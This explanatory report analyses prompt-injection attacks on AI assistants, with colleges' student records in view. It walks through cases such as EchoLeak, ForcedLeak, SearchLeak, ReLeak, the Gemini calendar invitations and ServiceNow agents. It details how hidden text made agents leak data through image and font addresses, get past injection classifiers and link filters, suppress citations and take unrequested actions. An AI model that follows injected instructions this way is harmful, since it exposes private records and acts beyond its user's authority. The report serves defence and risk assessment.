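The text in the description had no effect until an employee used the agent. In Noma's test, the employee asked it to check this lead, answer the lead's questions and draft an email with the results. The agent treated the questions in the description as part of the task. One was about mixing colours, and another was a request for the email addresses of the company's other leads. The agent could look these up because it had access to the wider database, although the employee had asked about only one person.

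The last instruction on the list was for the agent to include an image whose web address contained the answers. A browser loads an image by sending its address to the server that holds it, so whoever runs that server receives everything in the address. To guard against this, Salesforce allowed Agentforce to load images only from a list of trusted domains, but the registration of one of those domains had lapsed. Noma bought the domain for $5 and collected the data there.

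The flaw got a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, according to The Hacker News' *Salesforce patches critical ForcedLeak* (2025). Noma reported it on 28 July. According to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*, Salesforce had secured the domain again by 8 September and started enforcing a list of trusted web addresses for the agent's output. Salesforce described the new control as protection for data "after a successful prompt injection". It limits where the agent can send data, but attackers can still submit hostile text through the form.

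Another company, Capsule Security, soon found that attackers could use the same kind of entry point, public forms, to extract data from both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, according to the OECD incident entry *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026). Both vendors released patches.

Salesforce sells Agentforce to colleges for student recruitment, transfer credit and advising support. A "request information" form on an admissions page does the same job as Web-to-Lead, and a counsellor could easily ask the agent to answer a prospective student's questions. However, Noma chose the employee's request to suit its hidden text. If the employee had asked only for the person's company, the agent might not have followed that text. Noma also tested its own set-up, not a college's.

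### CoSnitch: links and saved memory

Many AI services accept a prompt in a link and open the chat page with the text already typed in. Normally the user has to press Enter to send it. In August 2026, the security company Varonis described an undocumented setting that removed this step in Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. When a user clicked an attacker's link that included the setting, Copilot ran the prompt as soon as the page loaded.

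A pre-filled prompt is especially difficult for a model trained to rank instructions by their source. The text arrives in the user's turn, so the model gives it the authority of the user, whom the attacker has tricked.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) reports that its researchers found the setting by asking Copilot why a link couldn't run a prompt by itself, then asking about the technical reason it gave. One of Copilot's refusals included the name of the setting and a description of the protections that were supposed to have disabled it. The researchers used that description to build a link that ran a prompt by itself.

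The prompt could make Copilot search any apps the user had connected to it, such as Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar. It then instructed Copilot to put the results in a web address and fetch that address, supposedly to summarise the page. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password. The attack continued even if the user closed the tab immediately.

The chain's other flaw let an attacker write to the assistant's "memory", which is text that the software saves and adds to the context of later conversations. Varonis made a web page with an ordinary article and hidden instructions. When a user asked Copilot to summarise the page, Copilot saved the attacker's text to its memory for that user and returned a normal-looking summary. To remove the text, the user would have to find the entry in the memory settings and delete it. Changing the password or logging out of every device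 wouldn't remove it.

Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft patched them on 18 August 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* gives their severity as 8.8 out of 10. Varonis, which sells data-security software, found no evidence that anyone had used the attack. Copilot Personal is different from the Microsoft 365 version that colleges license for staff. An advisor who used a personal account for work, for example by connecting it to a Drive folder of student files, would be exposed. However, the licensed version also had a problem with links. Varonis' *Reprompt*, which describes an earlier attack on Copilot, notes that a similar chain called SearchLeak affected the enterprise product.

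Businesses already use pre-filled links to plant memories in AI assistants. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers checked links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. Typically, a button labelled "Summarize with AI" opened the user's assistant with a request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Free software makes such buttons easy to add. All the companies were real businesses that wanted assistants to recommend them, and one of the prompts promoted an education service. Microsoft doesn't say how many of the attempts succeeded, only that results varied between assistants and over time.

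A company that sells online courses could use the same kind of button to make an advisor's assistant favour its courses. This wouldn't leak any records, but students could get worse advice for months before anyone questioned it.

### Hidden text in academic documents

Academics have already hidden text for AI systems to read. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) examined 18 manuscripts on the preprint site arXiv containing instructions meant for AI reviewers, such as to give only a positive review, hidden with white text and other methods. One author planned to withdraw the affected paper, while another defended the practice. In *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) saw the practice as an obvious extension of a trick that job applicants already used on résumé-sorting software.

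In a 2025 statement that Willison quoted, the organisers of ICML, a major machine-learning conference, called such prompts an attempt to subvert peer review. They allowed hidden text meant to detect reviewers who used AI against the rules. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) explains that the organisers used this method themselves in 2026, putting hidden instructions in the submitted PDFs that would subtly influence any review a language model wrote. They caught hundreds of reviewers, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*. Because some of these reviewers had also submitted papers, ICML rejected just under 500 papers over the violations.

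The ICML episode is good evidence that hidden text works outside a laboratory. Hundreds of people, many of them experts in machine learning, used AI on a PDF and submitted reviews without noticing that hidden text in the PDF had changed them. We can't calculate a success rate, because nobody knows how many other reviewers used a model that ignored the instructions or removed the text first. ICML says the measure isn't difficult to get around. The instructions also asked only for a small change to a review the model was already writing, so getting a model to send grades to a stranger should be considerably harder.

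Some instructors use the same trick on students, hiding an odd requirement in an assignment so that it shows up in the work of anyone who pasted the assignment into a chatbot. A course assistant that indexes assignments will read the hidden requirement too and might pass it on to an honest student who only asked for the due date.

Hostile text is easy to hide in a PDF because the file stores characters separately from their size, colour and font. Software that extracts the text usually keeps the characters and drops most of the formatting, so white text on a white page is extracted like any other text. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers with a less obvious method, altering a font so that a person would see harmless words such as "copyright information" where the software extracted an instruction. Selecting the text to check for white lettering wouldn't reveal anything wrong.

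The transfer student in the fictional case uses the simpler method and types the instruction in tiny white letters below the grading scale. In the open PDF, the advisor sees a slightly wide gap before the weekly topics. The advisor then asks the assistant to summarise this file, so the hidden lines don't have to rank above other passages to be retrieved.

The assistant's software then extracts the text, which discards the size and colour of the characters. If the software had instead given the model a picture of each page, the white letters would have been about as hard for the model to see as for the advisor. *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on hidden prompts in peer review, cites research showing that many services join a document's text to the operator instructions and the user's request. The context now contains a grading scale, a request for the other advisees' grades, and the topics for week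 one, all in the same plain text.

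## How student records get out

When an assistant follows a hidden instruction and looks up other students' grades, the grades haven't leaked yet, because they are still in its context, on servers that the college or its suppliers run. To steal them, an attacker has to get them somewhere an outsider can read them, usually by misusing an ordinary feature of the assistant. The table lists the main ways to do this. "Nothing" in the second column means nothing beyond using the assistant normally.

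| Exit | What the user has to do | What sends the data out | What the user might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | Nothing if the attacker is the user; otherwise pass the answer on | The chat window, or the user's own email | Other students' details in the text |
| An image that loads by itself | Nothing | The user's browser, sometimes with a supplier's server as a relay | A broken image, or nothing |
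| A link | Click it | The user's browser | An unexpected page |
| A tool that sends email | Nothing, unless the software asks for approval | The college's mail system | A message in the Sent folder |
| A tool that fetches web pages | Nothing | Usually the AI provider's server | Perhaps a note that the assistant opened a page |
| A file | Nothing | The file-storage provider's server | A new file |
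| Code that the assistant runs | Nothing | The AI provider's server | Perhaps a note that code ran |

Which machine sends the data, shown in the third column, affects whether a college can detect a leak. The college's network monitoring may record a request sent from an advisor's own computer, but a request sent from a supplier's server may never cross the college's network.

### The answer as an exit

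A student who gets an assistant to fetch a classmate's record can read it in the chat window. This can happen if, for example, the college connected the assistant through a single account that can read everyone's records.

An indirect injection can also leak records through the assistant's answer if someone sends that answer to the attacker. Suppose the advisor asks for a draft reply to the transfer student. Hidden text in the syllabus could make the assistant add other advisees' grades below the signature, and an advisor who checks only the first few lines would send them. An attentive advisor would notice the grades, so an attacker will usually prefer a route the advisor can't see.

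### How a grade ends up inside a web address

A web address identifies a server and the item requested from it. As in ForcedLeak, whoever runs the server receives everything in the address, and the server's log normally records it even if the item doesn't exist.

The hidden text in the transfer student's syllabus names an address outside the college. It could be an email address, since this assistant can send mail from the advisor's account. But an email would leave a copy in the advisor's Sent folder, so the transfer student has also included a web address. The hidden text tells the assistant to end its summary with an image from that web address, using a student number and a grade as the file name, so the image's full address ends in something like "4417302-C-minus".

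No such image exists, but the advisor's browser can't detect that without requesting it. It sends the request just as it would for a college logo, and the student number and grade arrive in the attacker's log. The advisor sees a good summary of a chemistry syllabus with a broken-image icon at the bottom. If the attacker's server returns a transparent image one pixel wide, the advisor doesn't see the icon. Marketers use the same method to find out who has opened their emails.

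Browsers and servers generally accept web addresses of at least 2,000 characters. A seven-digit student number, a letter grade and a separator take up about ten characters, so one image address could carry the grades of about 200 students.

The model in this example only writes text. Many chat windows format answers with Markdown, which uses punctuation marks to turn words into headings, links or images. The chat window converts the model's text, and the browser then makes the request.

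Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a security researcher's account of attacks on Microsoft's assistants, dates this kind of leak back to 2023. Microsoft fixed it first, in Bing Chat, and the makers of Claude, Bard, GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT followed. Browsers also load fonts and background pictures automatically, so data can still leak through them if a filter removes only ordinary images.

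A link carries data out in the same way, but only if someone clicks it. The attacker chooses the link's text, so the advisor may see "View full course outline" without looking at the address underneath.

### Tools, files and code

Some assistants can fetch web pages themselves, so an attack can leak data without using the user's browser. The ShadowLeak attack did this through ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which browses the web and writes reports, when a user had connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an email with visually hidden instructions made the feature find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from the provider's servers, so it might have left no trace in the victim's browser or the organisation's monitoring software. Researchers reported the flaw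 in June 2025, and it was fixed by early August.

Embrace The Red did something similar with Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser. The user uploaded a file, asked for a summary, and typed "yes" when Copilot asked whether the summary had helped. The file contained hidden instructions for Copilot to wait for that reply, then open a web address containing everything it had saved in its memory about the user.

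An assistant can leak student records through files in two ways. It can save the data in a shared folder that the attacker already has access to. A student who shares a project folder with an advisor has this access. The assistant can also put a web address containing the data inside a document. Software that processes the document may request that address automatically, so the attacker can receive the data without access to the file.

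Many assistants can also write and run short programs, for instance to average a column of grades. The provider runs this code in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that normally has no network connection. If the isolation fails, a program could send whole files straight to the attacker, whereas an image address has room for only a couple of thousand characters.

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot series

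Researchers have taken data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which many colleges use, through several of these routes in under two years. Microsoft has repeatedly tried to block them. The CVE numbers below identify each flaw in a public catalogue of security vulnerabilities.

| Attack | CVE number | How the text got in | Exit | Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | CVE-2025-32711 | Email | Image, relayed by Teams | May 2025 |
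| HTML preview attack | CVE-2026-24299 | Shared document | Font | 5 March 2026 |
| SearchLeak | CVE-2026-42824 | Link | Image, relayed by Bing | By June 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | CVE-2026-78501 | Email | Sandbox with a broken network barrier | 17 September 2026 |
| ReLeak, files | CVE-2026-124132 | Email | Generated document | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, images | CVE-2026-124115 | Email | Image, relayed by Bing | 15 November 2026 |

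### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, disclosed EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Copilot, on 11 June 2025. The attacker needed only to send an employee an email from any address. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the group's own account of the attack. The researchers divided one long email into sections on common office topics and repeated the instructions in each, so that Copilot would retrieve it in response to many different questions.

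EchoLeak was a zero-click attack, because the victim didn't have to open the email or click anything. The attack worked only when the victim asked Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the message.

The attack could reach everything in Copilot's context at that moment, including the conversation so far and whatever Copilot had fetched from the user's mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats. The attacker asked for the most sensitive item there. If an advisor had asked Copilot about a student in difficulty, that student's emails would probably have been in the context already.

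Copilot couldn't send email on its own, as Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, point out, so Aim Labs had to get the data out through the answer. Microsoft had put several safeguards in the way:

- A classifier, which is a model trained to recognise injections, screened incoming text. Aim Labs got past it by writing the email as if its instructions were for the human recipient, with no mention of AI.
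- Copilot removed external links from its answers. Markdown has a second way to write a link, with the address on a separate line, and the filter didn't recognise it. The same notation worked for images, so the victim no longer had to click.
- A content security policy told the browser which domains it could load images from. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and that service would fetch any address it received. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams passed the data on to the attacker.

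Copilot normally cites the messages it draws on, and a citation to the email might have alerted the victim. But the email included an instruction not to refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot didn't cite it.

Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that five months was very long for such a fix, and that part of the delay came from finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining the problem. Microsoft made the final repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. SC Media reported that, according to Microsoft's advisory, nobody had exploited the flaw.

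### The HTML preview attack

By autumn 2025, Copilot could display a small web page inside the chat. Embrace The Red reported in October that this preview created a new way for data to leak. Microsoft had removed ordinary images from the preview, so the researcher asked Copilot to write a page that used as many ways as possible to load external content. One method that worked was a background image. Fonts worked more widely because the content security policies allowed them from more sources.

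The preview was hidden by default and would have required a click to open, so the researcher added a request to show it, and Copilot opened it. In a demonstration, a user typed only "hi there" beside a malicious Word document, and the contents of an email leaked.

Embrace The Red also combined the font exit with Copilot's saved memory. A user uploaded an apparently harmless biography of Albert Einstein and asked for a summary. After the user's next reply, Copilot saved an instruction from the document. Whenever the user later pasted a password or code, Copilot displayed a preview that sent it to the researcher's server. An uploaded syllabus could have contained the same instruction, which would have affected the advisor's conversations about other students for weeks. Microsoft reported closing this memory route in December 2025, three months before it fixed the font exit.

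### SearchLeak

In June 2026, Varonis described an attack that began with a link to a genuine Microsoft address, so a filter that checks a link's domain would have let it through. Taler (2026) explains in *SearchLeak* that Copilot's enterprise search page accepted a question as part of the link. Copilot treated the question as instructions and followed them as soon as the page opened. Taler had used a similar link against the consumer version of Copilot and was surprised that it also worked on the business version.

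One click gave the attacker access to the victim's email and calendar, and to any SharePoint or OneDrive files that the victim could open and Copilot had indexed. In the demonstration, the attacker stole the title of an email, which can contain a security code. If an advisor's login to the student information system depends on an emailed code, an attacker who also has the password could use a stolen code to reach records that Copilot can't.

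Microsoft's safeguard converted any web formatting in Copilot's answer into plain text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it requested the image before the safeguard took effect. The content security policy also failed, because it allowed images from Bing, and Bing's image search would fetch a picture from any address to analyse it.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical, but its severity score was only 6.5 out of 10 because the attack needed a click. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had no evidence of malicious use, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. Scores differ even for a single flaw. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*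 notes.

### ReLeak

The team that found EchoLeak is now Cato AI Labs, part of the network security company Cato Networks. On 3 December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. All three start with an email that the victim doesn't have to open. When the victim asks an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieves the email and follows its instructions, with access to whatever the victim can read.

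The image attack again used Bing as a relay. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, compares it to SearchLeak, which needed a click.

The file attack made Copilot create a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document containing a web address with confidential data in it. Microsoft's servers, which process new files in OneDrive and SharePoint in the background, then requested that address. Antipov reports that the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody had opened the document. An advisor could have closed Copilot and started the next appointment by then.

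The code attack broke the network isolation of the code interpreter, the sandbox where Copilot runs programs. Microsoft guaranteed in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave the sandbox. The severity score was raised from 7.4 to 8.6.

Another group, Rubrik Zero Labs, had already broken out of a Copilot sandbox that year. It found the flaw in February, and Microsoft patched it by mid-March, according to *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* (Villamil, 2026). The lab's head, Joe Hladik, said the technique could have given an attacker control of hundreds, thousands or many more files, depending on how much the organisation stored.

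Cato reported its findings between 29 July and 20 August, and *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) gives the date of each fix. The sandbox repair took less than two months, but the other two exits stayed open until mid-November, through most of a fall semester. Microsoft also made these repairs on its own servers. Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks.

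### What each fix left open

Microsoft's changes after EchoLeak included removing the alternative link notation and embedded images from external content, according to Reddy and Gujral. The preview attack needed neither, because Copilot wrote a page that loaded a font. SearchLeak used a standard image tag and relied on the delay before Microsoft's safeguard cleaned up the answer.

SearchLeak sent data out through Bing, a route that could have been found much earlier. In 2025, Ravia published the full list of domains that Copilot's page could load images from, and Bing was on it. Aim Labs had used Teams to send data out, so closing that route still left Bing available a year later. ReLeak sent data through Bing again after Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak. Perhaps that fix covered only one Bing feature, or only attacks that began with a link.

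Many of Microsoft's individual fixes may well have held, but each addressed one route, and Microsoft kept adding features that created new ones. Copilot gained the HTML preview, and ReLeak misused Copilot's ability to create files and run code. The details mostly support this milder criticism rather than The Next Web's conclusion that each disclosure bypassed protections the previous fix was supposed to establish.

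No fix reliably kept hostile text out of the context. Faisal reports that Microsoft's injection filters failed against all three ReLeak attacks, more than a year after Aim Labs got past an earlier version with careful wording. Embrace The Red argues that vendors concentrate on the routes by which data can leave because outside communication is the only one of Willison's three conditions they can realistically control. If so, security depends on finding every route before an attacker does.

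With AI, finding attacks that succeed takes less work. Cato's researchers supervised AI agents that wrote test attacks, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Microsoft can use the same method to test new features before release, but criminals can use it too.

### Public evidence from campuses

These attacks were demonstrations by security researchers, mostly against general office software, and none is known to have stolen records from a college's advising assistant. The flaws still affected colleges that license Microsoft 365 Copilot for staff. Ravia wrote that, as far as Aim Labs knew, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented EchoLeak. United Nations University's *The Silent Threat Lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot* warned about EchoLeak but described it as a danger to company data.

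An advisor's email, files and chats would have been within reach. These often include transcripts, explanations for absences and perhaps a spreadsheet of advisees' grades. The student information system would have been out of reach unless the college had connected it to Copilot.

The Copilot attacks are weaker evidence about specialised advising products. For example, an assistant that displays only plain text can't leak records through images, and one that can't create files can't leak them that way. Each college would have to check its own product for each of these routes. The demonstrations also don't show how often anyone attempts such a theft, because the researchers chose the target, the data and usually the victim's question.

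Microsoft's statement that EchoLeak had affected no customers carries more weight than Cato's statement that it knew of no victims of ReLeak. Microsoft runs the servers where traces of an attack would be, while Cato is an outside company that can't inspect every Microsoft customer's traffic.

Colleges are often poorly placed to notice a leak. A stolen grade is still in the database, the advisor's summary looks normal, and the outgoing request may come from a Microsoft server. Public reports would therefore probably undercount campus leaks. They would also miss cases where a college discovered a leak but never learned that a prompt injection had caused it.

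## How injected text causes unintended actions

An attacker can do harm without taking any data. If an assistant can take actions, injected text may make it drop a student from a course, write a false note about a student or send a message in an advisor's name. Blocking every way that records can leak wouldn't prevent these actions.

### What assistants can change

Advising products are gaining these abilities quickly. In August 2025, EAB's *Navigate360 AI FAQ for Partners* (2025) listed three agents as planned, including a Task Agent for alerts and notes and a Campaign Agent for advising campaigns. EAB now advertises all three as part of Navigate360. TechnologyOne (2026) describes Guide, an assistant that can check whether a student meets a course's prerequisites, enrol the student and add the class to their calendar in one conversation. It can also help students book appointments.

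Salesforce offers an agent that helps students set up payment plans, though the company warns that some advertised features may not be available yet. Ellucian's agents let staff resolve holds or process changes through conversation, according to ListEdTech's *The Future of HigherEd*. A bot that mainly answers admissions questions may also write to a database. For example, Liaison's *Salesforce FAQ Agent Setup Guide* has the bot create or update a prospective student's contact and inquiry records.

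The table sorts such actions roughly from the easiest to undo to the hardest. The order is an estimate, since colleges have different rules.

| Action | Undoing it | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Add a task or calendar entry | Delete it | The user |
| Change a prospective student's contact details | Easy if the software keeps the old values | One applicant, who may miss messages |
| Book or cancel an appointment | Rebook, if slots remain | The student and the advisor |
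| Enrol a student in a course or drop one | Easy while registration is open and seats remain; otherwise staff must make an exception | The student, and anyone waiting for a seat |
| Set up a payment plan | Staff may have to cancel an agreement | The student and whoever pays the bill |
| Remove a hold | Staff can restore it, but the student may have registered in the meantime | The student and the college |
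| Write a case note | Staff can correct it, but colleagues may have acted on it | One student, possibly for years |
| Raise an alert | Closing it doesn't recall the notifications | The student and support staff |
| Send a message or campaign | Usually impossible once people have read it | One student or thousands |

The harm from the same action can depend on its timing. A student who is dropped from a course on the first morning of registration can probably re-enrol, but a week later the course may be full or the registration window described in Salesforce's *Explore Course Registration* may have closed. Dropping below full-time enrolment can also reduce a student's financial aid.

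Some actions trigger others. Salesforce's *Get to Know Student Success* describes software in which an alert can notify support staff and automatically assign the student a care plan. A false alert may do both before anyone closes it.

A college can limit which systems an agent can change. The University of Arizona's *How the U of A is Pioneering Agentic AI* describes a pilot in which the agent can write to only one system, the database that records contacts with students. It can read course and enrolment data but can't change them. Staff review the emails it drafts before sending them.

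### Why the receiving system accepts the request

Injected text can change a record only by making the model write a tool call, such as a request to drop a student from a course. The software around the model checks the request's format and attaches credentials to show the receiving system that the request comes from an authorised account. If the credentials are valid and the account has permission for the action, the receiving system carries out the request.

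Neither check examines the text that led the model to write the request. In the syllabus case, the assistant asks the student information system for the grades of everyone on the advisor's list. The advisor is logged in and has the right to see those grades, so the system returns them. The advisor might have wanted to make an identical request, and the log may show only that the advisor's account looked up some grades.

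This makes the assistant the confused deputy that David C described, since it uses the advisor's authority for someone who lacks it. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 account of an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for its debugging output. One user named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the file, and the billing information was lost.

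Hardy explained that the compiler "serves two masters". It had some authority from the user and some from Tymshare, but could not indicate which it was using for a given file. His solution was to replace file names with capabilities, which identify a file and grant access to it. A user could then pass on only the access they already had.

A programmer could identify each point where Tymshare's compiler wrote a file and specify whose authority applied. This is harder in an advising assistant, where the advisor's request and the student's hidden text can both contribute to a single tool call.

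### Calendar invitations that took control of Gemini

Google's Gemini assistants can read a user's email and calendar, control smart-home devices and open apps on an Android phone. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that an outsider with only the user's email address could use those abilities by sending a calendar invitation with instructions in its title.

The attack began when the user asked Gemini about upcoming events. A calendar agent fetched the event titles, including the hostile one, and passed them to the central model that ran the conversation. In one test, Gemini then deleted an event from the user's calendar. Nassi and colleagues rated this harm as minor because the victim could reschedule. The harm might be greater for a student who lost an advising appointment the day before registration.

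Google had allowed only the central model to start agents, to try to prevent one agent from misusing another. But the central model received the calendar agent's output, which included the hostile title. The title contained instructions to wait until the user typed something like "thanks" and then act. When the user did, the central model started the smart-home agent, which opened a window or turned on a boiler. In other tests, the assistant started a Zoom call that streamed video of the user, or opened a web address containing the titles of six meetings.

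Nassi and colleagues ran the attacks on their own accounts and gave no success rates. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a later analysis, notes that asking about the calendar doesn't guarantee that the hidden instructions take effect. Users can set their calendars to add invitations only from people they know, but this would do little to protect an advisor from a student who had already contacted them.

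Nassi and colleagues told Google about the attacks in February 2025. Before they published in August, Google added more confirmation requests for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection of injections. The researchers estimated that a combination of defences could reduce the risks to between "very low" and "medium", based on how much harder an attack would become, but they didn't test this estimate.

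### A ticket that led one ServiceNow agent to use another

ServiceNow's software handles support requests, such as the tickets people send to an IT help desk. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, tested two of ServiceNow's standard AI agents. One could read and categorise tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. Costello made both agents available to an administrator. He also created an ordinary user who could submit tickets but couldn't read other people's.

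The ordinary user submitted a ticket with hostile instructions in its description. These told any agent reading the ticket to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into this one, and to find another agent if it couldn't do that itself. When the administrator used the first agent on the ticket, that agent called on the second, which made the copy. The ordinary user could then read the confidential text by opening their own ticket.

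Both agents had the administrator's permissions, and ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role and email the contents of records to an outside address.

The copying attack needed only a record that the agent could write to and the attacker could read, not an email or a web address. On a campus where the attacker is a student, that record could be their own support request or an advising note that the college lets students see. So an assistant with no outside connections could still leak one student's record to another.

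The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025) quotes Costello as saying "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior". The default settings put agents on the same team and let them find each other. ServiceNow confirmed that this was intentional and clarified its documentation. AppOmni recommends separating agents by task and requiring a person to approve powerful actions. AppOmni has a commercial interest, since it announced a product that same month that blocks such attacks (AppOmni, 2025). It also chose an administrator as the victim, which made the possible damage unusually large, and didn't report how often the attack worked.

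*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent carried out unsafe actions 43.3% of the time in a November 2026 test using simulated office work. An automatic check that tracked where data had come from reduced this to 5.0%.

### Wrong advice and trusted links

An assistant that can't change records can still give advice that people act on. Syracuse University's Clementine searches the course catalogue but doesn't yet have access to students' degree records. The university's *Clementine Takes On Registration Season* (2026) reports that 2,038 students asked it 8,217 questions in its first 37 days, 41% of them during the five days of undergraduate registration. More than a third of its use was outside weekday office hours, when a student can't easily check an answer with an advisor.

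If an attacker planted a false prerequisite or deadline just before registration, many students could see it before staff noticed. Those who believed it would choose the wrong course or miss the real deadline. The college's systems would record nothing unusual, because any registrations would come from the students' own logins. Correcting the errors might require a separate petition from each student.

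Injected text can also mislead staff. The transfer student could have tried something more modest than stealing grades, such as adding a false claim to the summary that the chemistry course included laboratory work. The advisor might then have granted credit for it. Workday (2025) has announced agents that speed up transcript processing, so staff may increasingly see a model's version of a document before the document itself.

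A false statement can also end up in a student's file. When a staff member transcribes a meeting and then uploads a document, EAB's Meeting Summary Assistant adds the document's summary to the same report. A false claim from the document could therefore appear beside an accurate account of the meeting, and a colleague who read the report later might not know which statements came from the document.

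Phishing, which uses a fake message or website to get passwords or other personal details, also requires no access to records. In one test, Nassi and colleagues made Gemini recommend a crowdfunding project and provide a link to it. They argue that an attacker could substitute a fake login page, and that people would trust a link from Google's assistant more than one in a text message. They didn't measure how many people would click. Students would probably also trust a link from their college's chatbot, and the usual advice to check who sent a message wouldn't help, because the message really would come from the chatbot.

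TechnologyOne also offers colleges an ad-funded version of Guide. Students used to seeing promotions in the chat might find it harder to recognise one that an attacker injected.

### What an approval prompt should show

Many products ask a person to approve an action before the software takes it. This helps because an advisor who asked for a syllabus summary will probably notice a request to drop a student from a course. According to AppOmni, its ServiceNow attacks worked only when the agents' tools could run without approval.

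An advisor's approval is a less reliable safeguard when the request looks normal. Suppose the hidden text in the syllabus made the assistant save the other advisees' grades in a file called "chemistry credit review" and prepare an email to an address that looks like the one for the student's former college. The approval prompt might read "Send chemistry credit review to transfer office?", and a busy advisor would have little reason to refuse.

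Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure, because each part of the request looks acceptable and the problem is visible only from the earlier steps. In their example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Injected text makes the agent copy the raw invoice data into the report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor, who is an approved recipient.

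A description written by the model doesn't solve this problem, because the injected text that produced the action can also include instructions to describe it as harmless. Hossain and colleagues therefore take the information in their approval prompt from software that records what the agent did. The prompt shows the user's original restriction word for word, along with the exact tool, file and recipient. It then states the combined effect of the earlier steps and the proposed action, with links to the recorded steps so the user can check it. For the syllabus, that statement might be "This file contains other students' grades. Sending it will give them to someone outside the college." If the file or recipient changes after approval, the software has to check again.

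The approval should also be a button outside the conversation. The Gemini attacks used an ordinary "thanks" as the signal to act. If an assistant accepts a typed "yes" as approval, injected text could make it ask a harmless question and treat the answer as permission for a different action.

### How well people use these prompts

Hossain and colleagues tested their design on 80 volunteers, divided equally among four types of prompt. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

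| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

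Better information helped a great deal, but people using the best prompt still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organising those facts reduced unsafe approvals by a further estimated 7.9 percentage points, but this benefit is uncertain because the 95% credible interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two most detailed prompts.

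Results would probably be worse in real use. The volunteers knew their task was to judge requests, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe. An advisor might approve hundreds of harmless requests before seeing a hostile one. Carefully reviewing 60 requests a day, at 33 seconds each, would also take about 33 minutes. An advisor who refused harmless requests as often as the volunteers did would wrongly refuse eight or nine of those 60.

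People who use AI agents regularly often stop reading approval prompts. Before testing another permission system, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked its 16 participants about their habits. Three said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that 80 of 290 reports of problems with AI agents involved users who had turned on automatic approval. Another category, with 31 reports, involved prompts that didn't show what the command would do. These figures can't show how often approval fails, because people don't usually report the times it works. They also come mostly from technical work, where an agent may ask for permission hundreds of times in a session.

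Advisors will probably get fewer prompts, but the number may grow as assistants do more. The University of Arizona reports a 32-fold increase in "outreach productivity" from its pilot, in which staff review the emails the agent drafts. If staff now send many times more emails, they presumably spend much less time checking each one.

Users might pay more attention to approval requests if there were fewer of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests showing whether an action can be undone and requiring extra confirmation when it can't. A college could let an assistant add a calendar entry without asking, but require approval for a message to 500 students. Nassi and colleagues recommend notifying users of completed actions and providing a way to reverse them. Limited permissions may also help. *Options, Not Clicks* found that people granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often when the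 software offered suitable choices. An advisor might let the assistant look up grades only for the student whose file is open.

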